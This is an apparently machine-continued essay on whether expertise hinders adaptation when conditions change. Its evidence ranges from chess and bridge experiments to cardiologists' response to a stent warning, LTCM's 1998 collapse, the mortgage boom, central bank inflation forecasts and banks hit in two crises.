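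Experts' quick recognition of familiar situations is usually a great advantage. A grandmaster playing thirty club players at once can spend about a second at each board and beat nearly all of them. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an eye-tracking study in which stronger players looked more often at the pieces that mattered for the best move, and did so within the first five places their eyes rested. Quick recognition becomes a problem when a situation looks familiar but calls for an unusual response. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, described experienced nuclear power station controllers who stuck to well-practised routines after a malfunction had made those routines inappropriate.

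Automatic processing develops through repetition when the same signs always or nearly always require the same response. These are also the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein would trust an intuition. An expert who has spent a career in one stable environment therefore has both good reason and a strong tendency to rely on the first answer that comes to mind.

Experts can still control automatic actions. Bilalić and colleagues point out that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that expert table tennis players adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. The chess players also looked beyond the first answer, though many looked in the wrong place. Automatic recall can explain why the familiar answer comes first, but it cannot by itself explain why only some experts get past it.

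### Bridge players under new rules

Unlike the chess experiments, which kept the game the same, work that Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg published in 1989 and 1991 changed the rules of bridge. Experts and novices played the new versions against a computer. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change had the player of the lowest card in one round play first in the next, whereas in ordinary bridge the winner does.

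The deep changes set the bridge experts back more than the novices, who had more trouble with the surface changes. Experts plan several rounds ahead, and nearly every plan depends on who will lead, while novices have few such plans to disrupt. The experts still beat the novices at the altered game.

Professionals can have similar trouble with exceptions to a rule. Marchant, Robinson and colleagues (1991), in *Analogical Transfer and Expertise in Legal Reasoning*, studied how tax practitioners and students used one tax case to decide another. When the cases went against the general rule, the practitioners used the earlier case less than the students did, apparently because they knew the rule so well. The study measured transfer, the use of something learned in one setting in another. It does not show that students are better at tax work in general, or that they would keep their advantage once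 the practitioners had seen a few more exceptions.

Other studies of this kind are less convincing. Hecht and Proffitt reported in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of a liquid's surface in a tilted container. They thought long practice at carrying drinks had taught these workers to see the liquid in relation to its container. A better-controlled repetition two years later found instead that people with more experience of handling liquids did better. In 1998 Jennifer Wiley gave people a word-association puzzle whose misleading items suggested baseball terms, and those who knew more about baseball did worse on them. This shows that knowledge can get in the way, but the puzzle was designed to produce that effect.

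Bilalić and colleagues doubt that these results show experts to be inflexible. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. Waitresses are experts in serving drinks, not in judging angles, and knowing about baseball does not make anyone an expert in word puzzles. On this view, the fair way to test experts is to give them a hard problem in their own field, as the chess experiments did.

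The objection is persuasive for waitresses and baseball fans, because their own fields had not changed, but it is weaker for bridge and tax. When conditions in a field change, the people working in it have to deal with the new ones, even though the job often keeps its name. The loan officer still approves loans after the town's main employer starts cutting jobs. The bank needs to know how much to trust the officer's judgement then, whether or not the officer still counts as an expert. Defining expertise so that it ends when conditions change makes experts flexible by definition and leaves that question unanswered.

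### The first drop and the relearning that follows

As with the loan officer, a single test after a change cannot show how quickly people recover. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, separated the immediate drop from later relearning. Their participants practised a complex computer task whose rules changed partway through without warning. In simplified form, Lang and Bliese described each person's results with this equation:

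performance = starting level + a × (trials so far) + b × (0 before the change, 1 after) + c × (trials since the change)

The first coefficient, a, is the person's pace of learning before the change. The coefficient b is the immediate drop from the level the person would have reached if the earlier trend had continued. The coefficient c is how much faster the person improves after the change than before it, and it is negative if the person improves more slowly.

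Lang and Bliese studied whether people who score higher on tests of general mental ability adapt better. These people performed better before the change, but their performance fell more right after it. Lang and Bliese found no evidence that ability affected how quickly people relearned.

All the participants were learning the task, so these results compare people of different ability, not experts with novices. But the method could clear up much of the argument about experience. Suppose the loan officer, after dropping to 50 correct judgments in 100, improves by 3 a week, while the trainee, at 55, improves by 1. The officer overtakes the trainee in the third week, but if both improved by 1 a week, the trainee would stay ahead. The bridge and chess results don't show which pattern is more typical of experts.

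### How cardiologists responded to a safety warning

A stent is a small metal mesh tube that a cardiologist places in a narrowed artery to keep it open. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new type, the drug-eluting stent, which slowly releases a drug to stop the artery from narrowing again. It soon took as much as 90% of the market from plain metal stents. In 2006, after reports of harm, an FDA panel reviewed the evidence and found greater risks when doctors used the stents "off-label", for conditions that the approval did not cover and that were often more complex. The FDA recommended that doctors use fewer drug-eluting stents but did not require it. Within a few months the stents' market share had fallen to about 60%.

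Staats, KC and Gino (2018), in *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News*, used a warning about drug-eluting stents to study how experience affects the response to bad news. They examined about 147,000 procedures by 399 cardiologists in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2008. The doctors used fewer of the stents after the warning, but the researchers concluded that experience made them respond less to it and discount it faster over time. The experience of colleagues at the same hospital also affected how they responded.

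The published summary of the effect's size is confusing. *Resisting change in the face of negative news?*, an article from Staats's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, reports that each standard deviation of extra experience made a cardiologist 6.3% more likely to use the new stents before the warning and 2.8% more likely afterwards. If both figures compare more experienced doctors with less experienced ones, the gap shrank after the warning, so the experienced doctors cut back more. The figures fit the researchers' conclusion only if the 2.8% is added to the earlier 6.3%. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore the researchers' own account of their analysis, and the two percentages are a poor guide to the effect's size.

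Staats and colleagues also ran two laboratory studies to find out why experience might have this effect. They gave some participants an easy quiz, to make them feel expert, and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to keep investing after learning that an imaginary investment had gone badly. These studies deserve little weight. After allegations of fabricated data in some of Gino's other papers, which Gino denies, Gino's collaborators started a project called Many Co-Authors to record who handled the data in each study. According to its records, Gino was responsible for collecting and analysing the data from both laboratory studies, and neither co-author ever had the raw files. Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the data on cardiologists, so the field results do not share this problem. But without the laboratory studies, there is little evidence that overconfidence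 explains the field results. Experienced doctors might have had better reasons to continue, such as good results with their own patients.

A slow response is not always a mistake. Later reviews confirmed that drug-eluting stents were better for certain patients, and their use rose again. In *Do responses to news matter?*, Avdic, von Hinke and colleagues (2024) followed the same events in Sweden, where the share of drug-eluting stents fell from about 60% to under 10% in a year, then recovered after new national guidelines. They compared cardiologists who adopted the stents quickly after the earlier good news with those who adopted them more slowly. The slower doctors' patients had fewer serious complications. These doctors chose patients for the new stents more carefully and used them off-label less often, but this explained only part of the difference.

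Being slow to accept good news about a new device is different from being slow to accept bad news about a familiar one, and Avdic and colleagues did not sort doctors by experience in this comparison. Still, their results show why researchers need to know patients' outcomes before calling a slow response a failure. A cardiologist who stopped using the stents except in approved cases might have seemed stubborn in the Pennsylvania figures despite doing what the evidence supported.

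A study of another change in advice found that some kinds of expertise made doctors quicker to respond. In January 2006 two American heart associations recommended drugs instead of stents for most patients with milder chest pain from stable heart disease. Greenwood, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Physician Heal Thyself?*, examined hospital admissions in Florida from 2001 to 2010. Doctors slowly changed their practice, generally distinguishing between mild and severe cases as they did. Knowledge of the specific task and renewed board certification, which involves further study and assessment, made more difference to how quickly they changed than the quality of their medical education or the length of their career.

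The two American studies measured experience differently. The Pennsylvania study, as Avdic and colleagues describe it, measured it by the number of procedures a doctor had performed. In the Florida study, retraining mattered more than years in the profession. Perhaps repeating a procedure strengthens a habit, while renewed study gives doctors a reason to question it. But the studies also concerned different decisions (which stent to use and whether to use one at all), and doctors who renew their certification may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

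### Dane's account of entrenchment

Erik Dane, who studies organisations, proposed cognitive entrenchment as a general explanation for such findings. The term means high stability in an expert's schemas, the organised knowledge the expert has of a domain. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) starts from research suggesting that as people gain expertise, they get stuck on familiar solutions, have more trouble adapting to new conditions and produce fewer original ideas. Stable schemas could cause this in bridge, for example, because an expert's plans fit together and many of them depend on the rule about who leads. Changing that rule means revising many plans at once.

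Dane argues that experts can avoid these costs without giving up their expertise, because entrenchment also depends on their work environment and where they direct their attention. Experts in a changing environment have to keep revising what they know. Attention to matters outside their domain can also weaken entrenchment by bringing them ideas that their schemas do not supply. An expert in a predictable job who thinks about little else would be the most entrenched.

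The bridge results fit this account well, since experts had the most trouble when a change disrupted the relations among the things they knew. The chess results fit it less well. The strongest players resisted the set effect best, which supports Dane's claim that expertise and flexibility can go together. But grandmasters and Candidate Masters play the same game, and nobody showed that the grandmasters paid more attention to things outside chess. Their larger and more detailed store of chess patterns is a simpler explanation.

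Cardiology is also hard to reconcile with Dane's view of the environment. New devices and guidelines arrive often, which on that view should have kept the Pennsylvania doctors flexible, yet the most practised ones reportedly resisted the warning. The benefit of recertification in Florida is more encouraging, but it came from renewed study of medicine and does not show whether interests outside medicine help.

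These studies all measured how people behaved, not how stable experts' schemas were, so one can infer entrenchment from them only by assuming that Dane's explanation is right. A better test would train people to the same level of skill, some in steady conditions and others in varied ones, and then change the task for everyone. Some studies of pilot training come close to this.

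## Financial crises in which a calm record misled experts

When financial markets change abruptly, experienced professionals have to act under new conditions, and the size of their losses often becomes public. These cases are harder to interpret than the chess and bridge experiments because the losses can have several causes. A trader who loses a fortune after years of calm may have relied too much on experience from those years, but may also have taken excessive risks to earn a bonus, or borrowed so heavily that a modest error caused a huge loss.

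### Value at risk

Banks and investment funds use past prices to estimate how much they could lose. One such estimate, value at risk, is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's 99% value at risk is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one day in 100. *Value at Risk (A)*, a Columbia Business School text, describes how this measure quickly became the most important benchmark for the risk of complex portfolios after the collapse of Barings Bank and other costly failures.

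*Value at Risk* explains a simple way to calculate a 99% loss limit from past daily returns, perhaps 100 of them. The analyst measures how widely the returns vary, often assumes that they average zero, and treats them as following a bell curve. On such a curve, a loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. If daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.6% in calm years, the limit is about 1.4% of the portfolio's value (0.6 × 2.33).

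Suppose the standard deviation then rises to 2%. A loss of 1.4% is now 0.7 standard deviations, so losses pass the limit on about 24% of days instead of 1%, or about 60 times in a year of 250 trading days instead of two or three. The average size of these losses also grows, from 1.6% to 2.6%. The calculated limit rises as volatile days enter the record, but by then the firm has already taken losses and may have trouble selling what it owns. A shorter record would raise the limit sooner, but it would have the same drawbacks that the loan officer faced.

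### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. Its head, John Meriwether, had led a celebrated group of bond traders at Salomon Brothers, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in 1997. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), a committee of senior American officials, investigated the fund in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*. LTCM returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997.

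LTCM mostly bet that price gaps between similar assets would close. For example, the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split their combined income in a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares, so it would profit if the gap closed, whatever happened to the price of oil.

The partners had also learned that their bets rarely lost money at the same time. Five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or lower between the bets, according to *Arbitrage*, a chapter by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in a 2006 book based partly on interviews with the partners. But the partners knew that they and their competitors might make the bets move together, so they assumed correlations of about 0.3 in their calculations. They also tested the fund against imagined disasters, such as a stock market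 crash, and bought what was in effect insurance against a default by Italy.

The safety margin was too small. LTCM had 13 major positions in August 1998. If 13 bets are equally large and equally volatile, the volatility of the whole portfolio is √((1 + 12ρ)/13) times that of a single bet, where ρ is the correlation between any two. The correlation of 0.1 in the five-year record gives 41%, and the 0.3 that LTCM assumed for safety gives 59%. During the crisis, correlations rose to about 0.7, which gives 85%, about twice the volatility that the record implied.

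The crisis began on August 17, when Russia defaulted on part of its debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but worried investors everywhere rushed to buy assets that were safe and easy to sell. The price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow widened nearly all at once. The premium on Royal Dutch shares at times exceeded 17%. In August the fund lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital.

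Higher correlations alone cannot explain a loss of that size. LTCM's risk model estimated the volatility of the fund's value at 14.5% a year, or about 4% a month. With correlations of 0.7 instead of 0.3, the monthly figure would have been only about 6%. The individual gaps must therefore also have moved much further than usual. The President's Working Group found that other firms also lost far more than was likely according to risk models estimated in calmer periods.

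Few of the warning signs would have shown up in five years of prices. Good opportunities had become much scarcer as other firms copied LTCM's trades. In January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors who had been unable to get into LTCM. In July the new owner of Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing the American trading desk that Meriwether's group had once run, then quickly sold many positions similar to LTCM's. By the end of that month LTCM had lost about 15% of its capital for the year.

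The partners responded as their experience had taught them. A wider gap yields a larger profit when it closes, so on September 2 Meriwether sent investors a letter saying that the opportunities were among the best LTCM had ever seen and asking for more money. The reasoning about value was sound, and the Royal Dutch gap did close in 2001. But the letter leaked within minutes. Other traders avoided or sold whatever they thought LTCM owned, and its trading partners demanded as much collateral as they could get before it failed. On September 23, fourteen firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. LTCM lost more than 90% of its capital, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

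### Whether incentives, leverage or crowding explain LTCM's losses

LTCM's managers earned fees on its profits, which gave them a reason to borrow more. But they also had much of their own money in the fund. *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*, in Times Higher Education, puts the partners' stake at $150 million in 1994 and $1.6 billion in 1998. With that much to lose, they probably would not have taken a risk they knew could ruin them. More likely, the fees encouraged them to take a little more risk than they should have while they thought they were being careful.

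Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold larger positions, explains more. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors without shrinking its positions. Its assets in August 1998 were more than 25 times the capital it had held in January, so a loss of 4% on those assets would have wiped out that capital. MacKenzie objects that leverage explains why the fund was vulnerable but not what caused its losses, and notes that the five largest investment banks had average leverage of 27 to 1 at the end of 1998. But the President's Working Group judged LTCM's exposure to some market risks to be several times that of a typical large dealer, so comparing leverage alone understates the fund's risk.

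The calm record also helped LTCM borrow. Lenders accepted little information about its risks because of its partners' reputation and past returns, so leverage and misleading experience are not entirely competing explanations for its collapse.

MacKenzie argues that crowding was the decisive problem. So many firms had copied LTCM that when some had to sell, they pushed prices against all the others, which then had to sell too. He tested this by comparing swap spreads in different countries. A swap spread is the gap between the fixed interest rate in a common type of contract between financial firms and the yield on a government bond. It should widen in any panic, because banks can fail. The table gives average spreads in hundredths of a percentage point.

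| Country | LTCM's bet | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Spread would narrow | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Spread would narrow | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Spread would widen | 17 | 23 | 6 |

Spreads widened most where this would hurt LTCM and its imitators, a pattern that a general rush to safety would not explain. The attacks of September 11, 2001 set off another rush to safety when firms had perhaps a tenth as much money in these trades, and Meriwether's next fund roughly broke even that month. This evidence is good but not independent, because the price data came from Meriwether's new firm and blaming crowded trades reflects better on the partners than blaming their judgement.

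Risk limits may have added to the forced selling. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, describes the fear that when volatility rises, many banks using value at risk will reach their limits together and sell, making prices more volatile still. One trader told MacKenzie that some banks had closed positions for this reason in 1998. But Jorion examined the capital that banks had to hold under value-at-risk rules, and he disputes that these rules made the crisis worse.

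Jorion (1999), in *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, puts more of the blame on how LTCM used its data. The fund relied on a short history and used the same estimates both to choose positions and to measure their risk. This method favours positions that happened to look safe in that history. If 100 trades are equally risky and a fund picks the ten with the lowest past volatility, that volatility will understate their risk.

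Several of the partners had traded through the crash of 1987, and the fund had opened amid the bond losses of 1994, so inexperience of turmoil was not the main problem. Experience had taught them that a wide price gap attracts buyers, who help to close it. By 1998 many of those potential buyers already held the same positions and were selling them, a structural break that LTCM's own success had helped to cause. The partners expected to be able to wait in good part because of their experience, and being wrong ruined them because the fund was leveraged. Nothing suggests that novices would have done better, since firms that had copied LTCM lost money too.

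### American mortgage securities before 2008

In the American housing boom, experts relied on a similar belief that losses in different places would not occur at the same time. Banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and sold them in slices. The riskiest slice took the first losses, and the safest lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies, which the issuers paid, gave many of the safest slices their highest rating.

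Such a grade depends heavily on whether borrowers default for separate reasons. In an invented pool of 100 loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the top slice has about a one in 27,000 chance of losing money. But suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and each borrower's chance of default is 23% if they fall and 3% if they don't. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the top slice loses money nearly one time in ten. Years without a national fall in prices would give little warning of this, because defaults in those years would average only 3%.

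House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. In Los Angeles they rose by over 170% and fell by over 40%. The rapid rise was a warning sign, and economists including Robert Shiller were writing about possible errors in buyers' beliefs at the time. Many professionals were still not worried. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed many mortgage-backed securities, told investors that he could not imagine a reasonable scenario in which it would lose even a dollar on them. The American government had to rescue AIG the following year.

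Many people believe that Wall Street knew the crisis was coming. The official inquiry wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", and later lawsuits uncovered emails in which employees called their own products garbage. If insiders did know, the cause would be bad incentives rather than misleading experience.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining how people who worked in mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. A banker may sell bad securities to earn a bonus, but has no such incentive to overpay for a holiday house. The researchers took names from the attendance list of the largest mortgage securities conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They then used public property records to trace home purchases and sales by 400 people, mostly vice presidents and managing directors at firms that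 issued or invested in these securities.

They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not follow housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers outside real estate, matched to the managers by age and place of work. The analysts worked for similar firms and also had rising incomes, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. The first two rows of the table show behaviour in 2005, the year the managers' buying most exceeded the analysts'. The last row compares each group's returns from 2000 to 2010 with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start.

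| | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes or more expensive replacements bought, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Gain or loss from trading, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The managers did not sell before the crash or hold back from buying. After adjustment for age, their trading results were 2.7 points worse than the analysts', a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them, although the sellers are usually the ones accused of knowing the truth.

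Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers expected a crash but bought houses anyway because they were suddenly richer. The managers' average income, as stated on mortgage applications, did rise by 37% between the years before the boom and the boom itself, compared with 16% for the analysts. But if they had thought the good times would soon end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and there was little sign that they did, though the income data were poor. The managers were also quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests that they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

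The researchers could not see the managers' other investments, some of which may have been bets against housing. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, who had weak credit and whose loans were among the first to fail. They could have known that many of those loans were bad without expecting prices to fall nationwide, which would explain both the scornful emails and the holiday homes.

The study therefore makes it unlikely that most of these managers knew a national crash was coming, but it does not rule out that incentives contributed. Cheng and colleagues cite ample evidence that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could pass the loans on, and they note that pay can shape what people come to believe. Leverage then spread the damage, as it had for LTCM. Easy credit also helped push up house prices, and borrowers in trouble can usually sell or refinance a house that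 has risen in value, so the boom kept defaults low. Lenders who took those low defaults as proof of good lending mistook an effect of the boom for a lasting fact about borrowers.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to experience. The three groups were of similar ages, so the study compares specialists with outsiders rather than long careers with short ones. The people who worked in mortgages did worse with their own homes than analysts who knew less about the business. That might reflect what they had seen at work, or the optimism of the people around them. A preliminary version, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), reported that real estate lawyers did better than the managers, so familiarity with housing was not always a handicap. Neither version tested employees of the rating agencies, and the researchers accept that the managers might not have detected the bubble even if they had carefully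 used everything they knew.

### Inflation forecasts in 2021 and 2022

Central bank forecasters' mistakes about inflation are a useful comparison because these forecasters do not earn bonuses for selling mortgages or have leveraged bets to unwind. For years before the pandemic, inflation in rich countries had been low and fairly steady. Many forecasters had come to assume that long-term expectations were "anchored", meaning that businesses and households would keep expecting inflation near the official target even if prices briefly rose faster. In that case, a burst of inflation should fade without much intervention.

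Then the pandemic disrupted supply chains, economies reopened, and energy prices rose sharply, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. British inflation reached 11% that October, against a target of 2%. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The table, from *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), shows the typical error, in percentage points, of inflation forecasts made a year ahead.

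| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway's Norges Bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

A good record in calm years did not predict a good one afterwards. The Riksbank had the smallest errors before the pandemic and the largest after it, while Norges Bank went from the largest to the second smallest. This may be chance, since there were so few banks and each country had different shocks.

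The Bank of England's forecast errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters. That counts against explanations specific to the Bank, such as political pressure or the outdated software and poorly maintained models that Bernanke criticised. The two sets of forecasts are not fully independent, since outsiders can read the Bank's, but central banks abroad made similar mistakes. Bernanke concluded that global shocks were the main cause and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

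A shock can make an inflation forecast fail without any structural break. For example, gas prices may rise more than anyone expected but affect inflation as they always have. But if forecasters know the price of gas and still underestimate how much wages and other prices will rise in response, the relation they learned has changed or was wrong to begin with. Forecasts can also fail for other reasons. In February 2021 the Bank predicted too much unemployment, partly because its conventions required it to ignore a widely expected extension of the government's furlough scheme.

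Misplaced trust in old relations probably played a part. The Bank at first considered the rise in inflation temporary, which the Economics Observatory, in *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*, attributes to too much faith in anchored expectations. Bernanke recommended that the Bank stop assuming in its models that long-term expectations are always well anchored. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason for such caution. He argued that relations estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This reasoning, now known as the Lucas critique, also applies to expectations. People had expected inflation near 2% partly because they were used to it, so a long period of much higher inflation could change the behaviour that the forecasts relied on.

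The Bank's routine may also have slowed its response. Its staff made each forecast by slightly changing the previous one, and used their judgement to cover up problems with the models. Bernanke warned that this could hide real changes in the economy. The staff resembled Massey and Wu's students, who adjusted their last stated probability too little. Central banks were relatively slow to raise interest rates, though the Bank of England started before the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. Nobody can say exactly how much harm the delay did, because raising rates earlier would have reduced inflation but also slowed the recovery from the pandemic.

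Economists disagree about how badly the Bank did. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting at the Bank of England*, think the review exposes "deep-seated failings" behind its diplomatic language. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large recent errors. Both can be right, since a forecaster can become much less accurate and still do at least as well as the alternatives. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations.

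Experience probably explains less here than in the other two cases. It can't explain why forecasters failed to foresee a war or a pandemic, but it may well have made them too slow to accept that high inflation would last. Bernanke recommended that the staff draw attention to large errors that remain after allowing for surprises in the forecast's outside assumptions, such as energy prices and government policy. This would help to separate the effect of experience from that of unforeseen events. The typical error of 4.60 points includes the effect of surprises in those assumptions, so it overstates the error caused by the Bank's trust in old economic relationships.

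## Whether living through an earlier crisis helps in the next one

Some professionals who face a financial crisis have been through an earlier one, and others have not. Comparing how the two groups behave in the same crisis gives a better idea of the effect of experience than the story of a single fund or central bank can.

Greenwood and Nagel (2009), in *Inexperienced investors and bubbles*, compared younger and older mutual fund managers during the technology bubble of the late 1990s, using age as a rough measure of experience. Around the peak, younger managers' funds were more heavily invested in technology stocks than older managers' funds, after allowing for each fund's style. Younger managers, but not older ones, also chased trends, buying more technology stock after prices had risen.

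Age is an imperfect measure of experience, because a 30-year-old manager probably also has less money and a less established reputation than an older one. Greenwood and Nagel did not show that the older managers were cautious because of what they had lived through. Youth also cannot explain the whole bubble. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, institutions made 63.6% of active purchases of technology stocks between January 1997 and March 2000, and the most aggressive institutions were hedge funds.

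### Bond managers who were hurt in 1998

Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2015), in *Who Neglects Risk?*, measured experience as the number of years since a manager first ran a mutual fund. They studied what 757 American bond and mixed funds held in 2007, just before mortgage securities collapsed. They counted a fund as inexperienced if, at the end of 2004, its managers had less than the median experience of roughly eight years.

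The researchers looked at two new kinds of security: those backed by subprime and other substandard home loans, and collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other debts. In 2003 the inexperienced and seasoned managers both had about 3% of their portfolios in these securities. By 2007 the inexperienced managers had 8.5% and the seasoned ones 4.5%. After adjusting for fund type, fund size and other factors, the researchers still found a gap of 3.4 percentage points. The inexperienced managers were hardly reckless by the standards of the time, though, since these securities made up about 10% of the long-term bond market.

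The managers' past experiences seem to have mattered as much as how long they had worked. Inexperienced managers held more of the new securities only if they worked where house prices had risen fast. Elsewhere they behaved much like seasoned managers, although the loans behind the securities came from all over the country. A manager's average return from 1995 to 2005 made no difference, but managers held more if they had avoided a very bad return or if their worst return was further in the past.

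Some of the managers had also run funds during the 1998 crisis that ruined LTCM. Those who had escaped the worst losses that year held more of the new securities in 2007, as did those who had escaped the worst withdrawals by investors. These differences were larger among managers who had been fairly new to the job in 1998. This is the best evidence in the study, because a lasting taste for risk would produce the opposite pattern, with the same managers losing more in 1998 and buying more in 2007.

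The evidence that simply working through the 1998 crisis made a difference is weaker. Chernenko and colleagues compared managers who started before and after various dates. If missing the crisis mattered most, the gap between the two groups should be largest when the dividing line is January 1999. The gap there is only 0.7 points, compared with 3.4 points when the line is January 1997, which puts some managers who worked through the crisis in the inexperienced group. The dates are imprecise because most funds had several managers and the researchers averaged their experience. Still, managers seem to have learned more from having a bad result in 1998 than from watching others have one.

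The gap between new and veteran managers could arise because firms fire risk-takers, so that those who last in the job are cautious by temperament. But this would not explain why veterans who did well in 1998 bought more than veterans who did badly. Newer managers might also have had more to gain from a risky bet, but investors rewarded good returns with new money about equally in both groups, and the newer managers' extra holdings did not bring them higher returns before the crisis. Age explains little of the gap, since dividing the managers by age instead of experience gave a difference of only about one point.

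The managers' own wealth is harder to rule out, because the study did not measure it. Wealth probably matters less for people who invest other people's money than for households. The study also could not establish whether a bad year changed what managers expected or just made them more afraid of losses.

The seasoned managers' caution helped their clients. During the crisis, inexperienced managers cut their holdings from 8.5% to 3.5%, selling more than seasoned managers did, and the securities the inexperienced managers had bought suffered larger write-downs. The two groups had earned very similar returns before the crisis, so the seasoned managers' clients seem to have given up little return.

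### Banks that were hit twice

Even if a bad 1998 made fund managers careful, living through it did not prevent every bank from failing in 2008. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both years. He was quoted in March 2008 as saying, "We learned a ton in '98", but the bank went bankrupt that September.

In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) tested whether living through one crisis helps in the next, using 347 American banks and other lenders that existed in both 1998 and 2006. They compared how far each lender's shares fell from the start of August 1998 to their lowest point that year (26% on average) with the shares' annualised return from July 2007 to December 2008 (−31% on average).

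Banks that did badly in 1998 did badly again in the later crisis. For each extra percentage point a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost another 0.66 points a year the second time. Most of the effect came from the banks with the worst results in 1998. Shares in the worst fifth returned almost 23 points a year less than those in the best fifth, or 17 points less after allowing for leverage, size and several other differences. The pattern appeared among the larger half of banks but not the smaller half.

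Banks with lower returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail. By the end of 2009, 26 of the banks (7.5%) had failed. The chance of failure was 5 percentage points higher for a bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 percentage points) lower.

The link was specific to crises. Returns over a similar stretch of 1997, when there was no crisis, did not predict which banks would suffer ten years later, and returns during the 1998 crisis did not predict returns in the calm period from July 2005 to December 2006. Something about certain banks made them vulnerable in a crisis, and it lasted for nearly a decade.

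The way banks did business partly explains why some did badly in both crises. Banks in the worst third both times had grown much faster than others in the three years before each crisis. They also had more leverage and relied more on short-term funding, which lenders can quickly withdraw. In 2006, short-term funding made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at other institutions. But growth and short-term funding did not fully explain the link between banks' performance in the two crises. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012), summarising the published paper, mentions a lasting "risk culture" as another possible explanation.

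Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that banks did not change their business models or become more cautious after 1998. The evidence for this is good but indirect. A bank may have learned something and still have been riskier than its rivals. Comparing the worst-hit banks with their rivals shows that whatever they learned was too little to close the gap, but it can't show how they would have done without the lesson. The sample also leaves out banks that closed or were absorbed before 2006, which may include some of those that 1998 hurt most. And some banks may have bought assets they thought were safer but that then collapsed. The researchers raise this last possibility and say there is no good way to exclude it.

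Changing course is also much harder for a bank than for a fund manager. A manager who distrusts a security can leave it out of the portfolio, but a bank that wants to depend less on short-term loans has to find other funding, which usually costs more. It may also have to grow more slowly while its rivals make record profits. One Goldman Sachs executive decided after 1998 that the firm should never depend on short-term funding again, and in 2004 got permission to borrow for longer periods.

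The link between the two crises was not measurably different in the 43% of banks that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. Chief executives who had learned from 1998 should have weakened the link, while those with a lasting taste for risk should have strengthened it, so the two effects could have cancelled out across banks.

The researchers also found that a strong recovery after 1998 did not predict worse returns in the later crisis, once they allowed for other differences between banks. They tested this because some banks might have learned the wrong lesson. Markets recovered quickly after 1998, and investors who bought risky bonds at the bottom made large profits, so a bank that recovered strongly might have concluded that it could wait out the next crisis too.

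### A formula for the weight of experience

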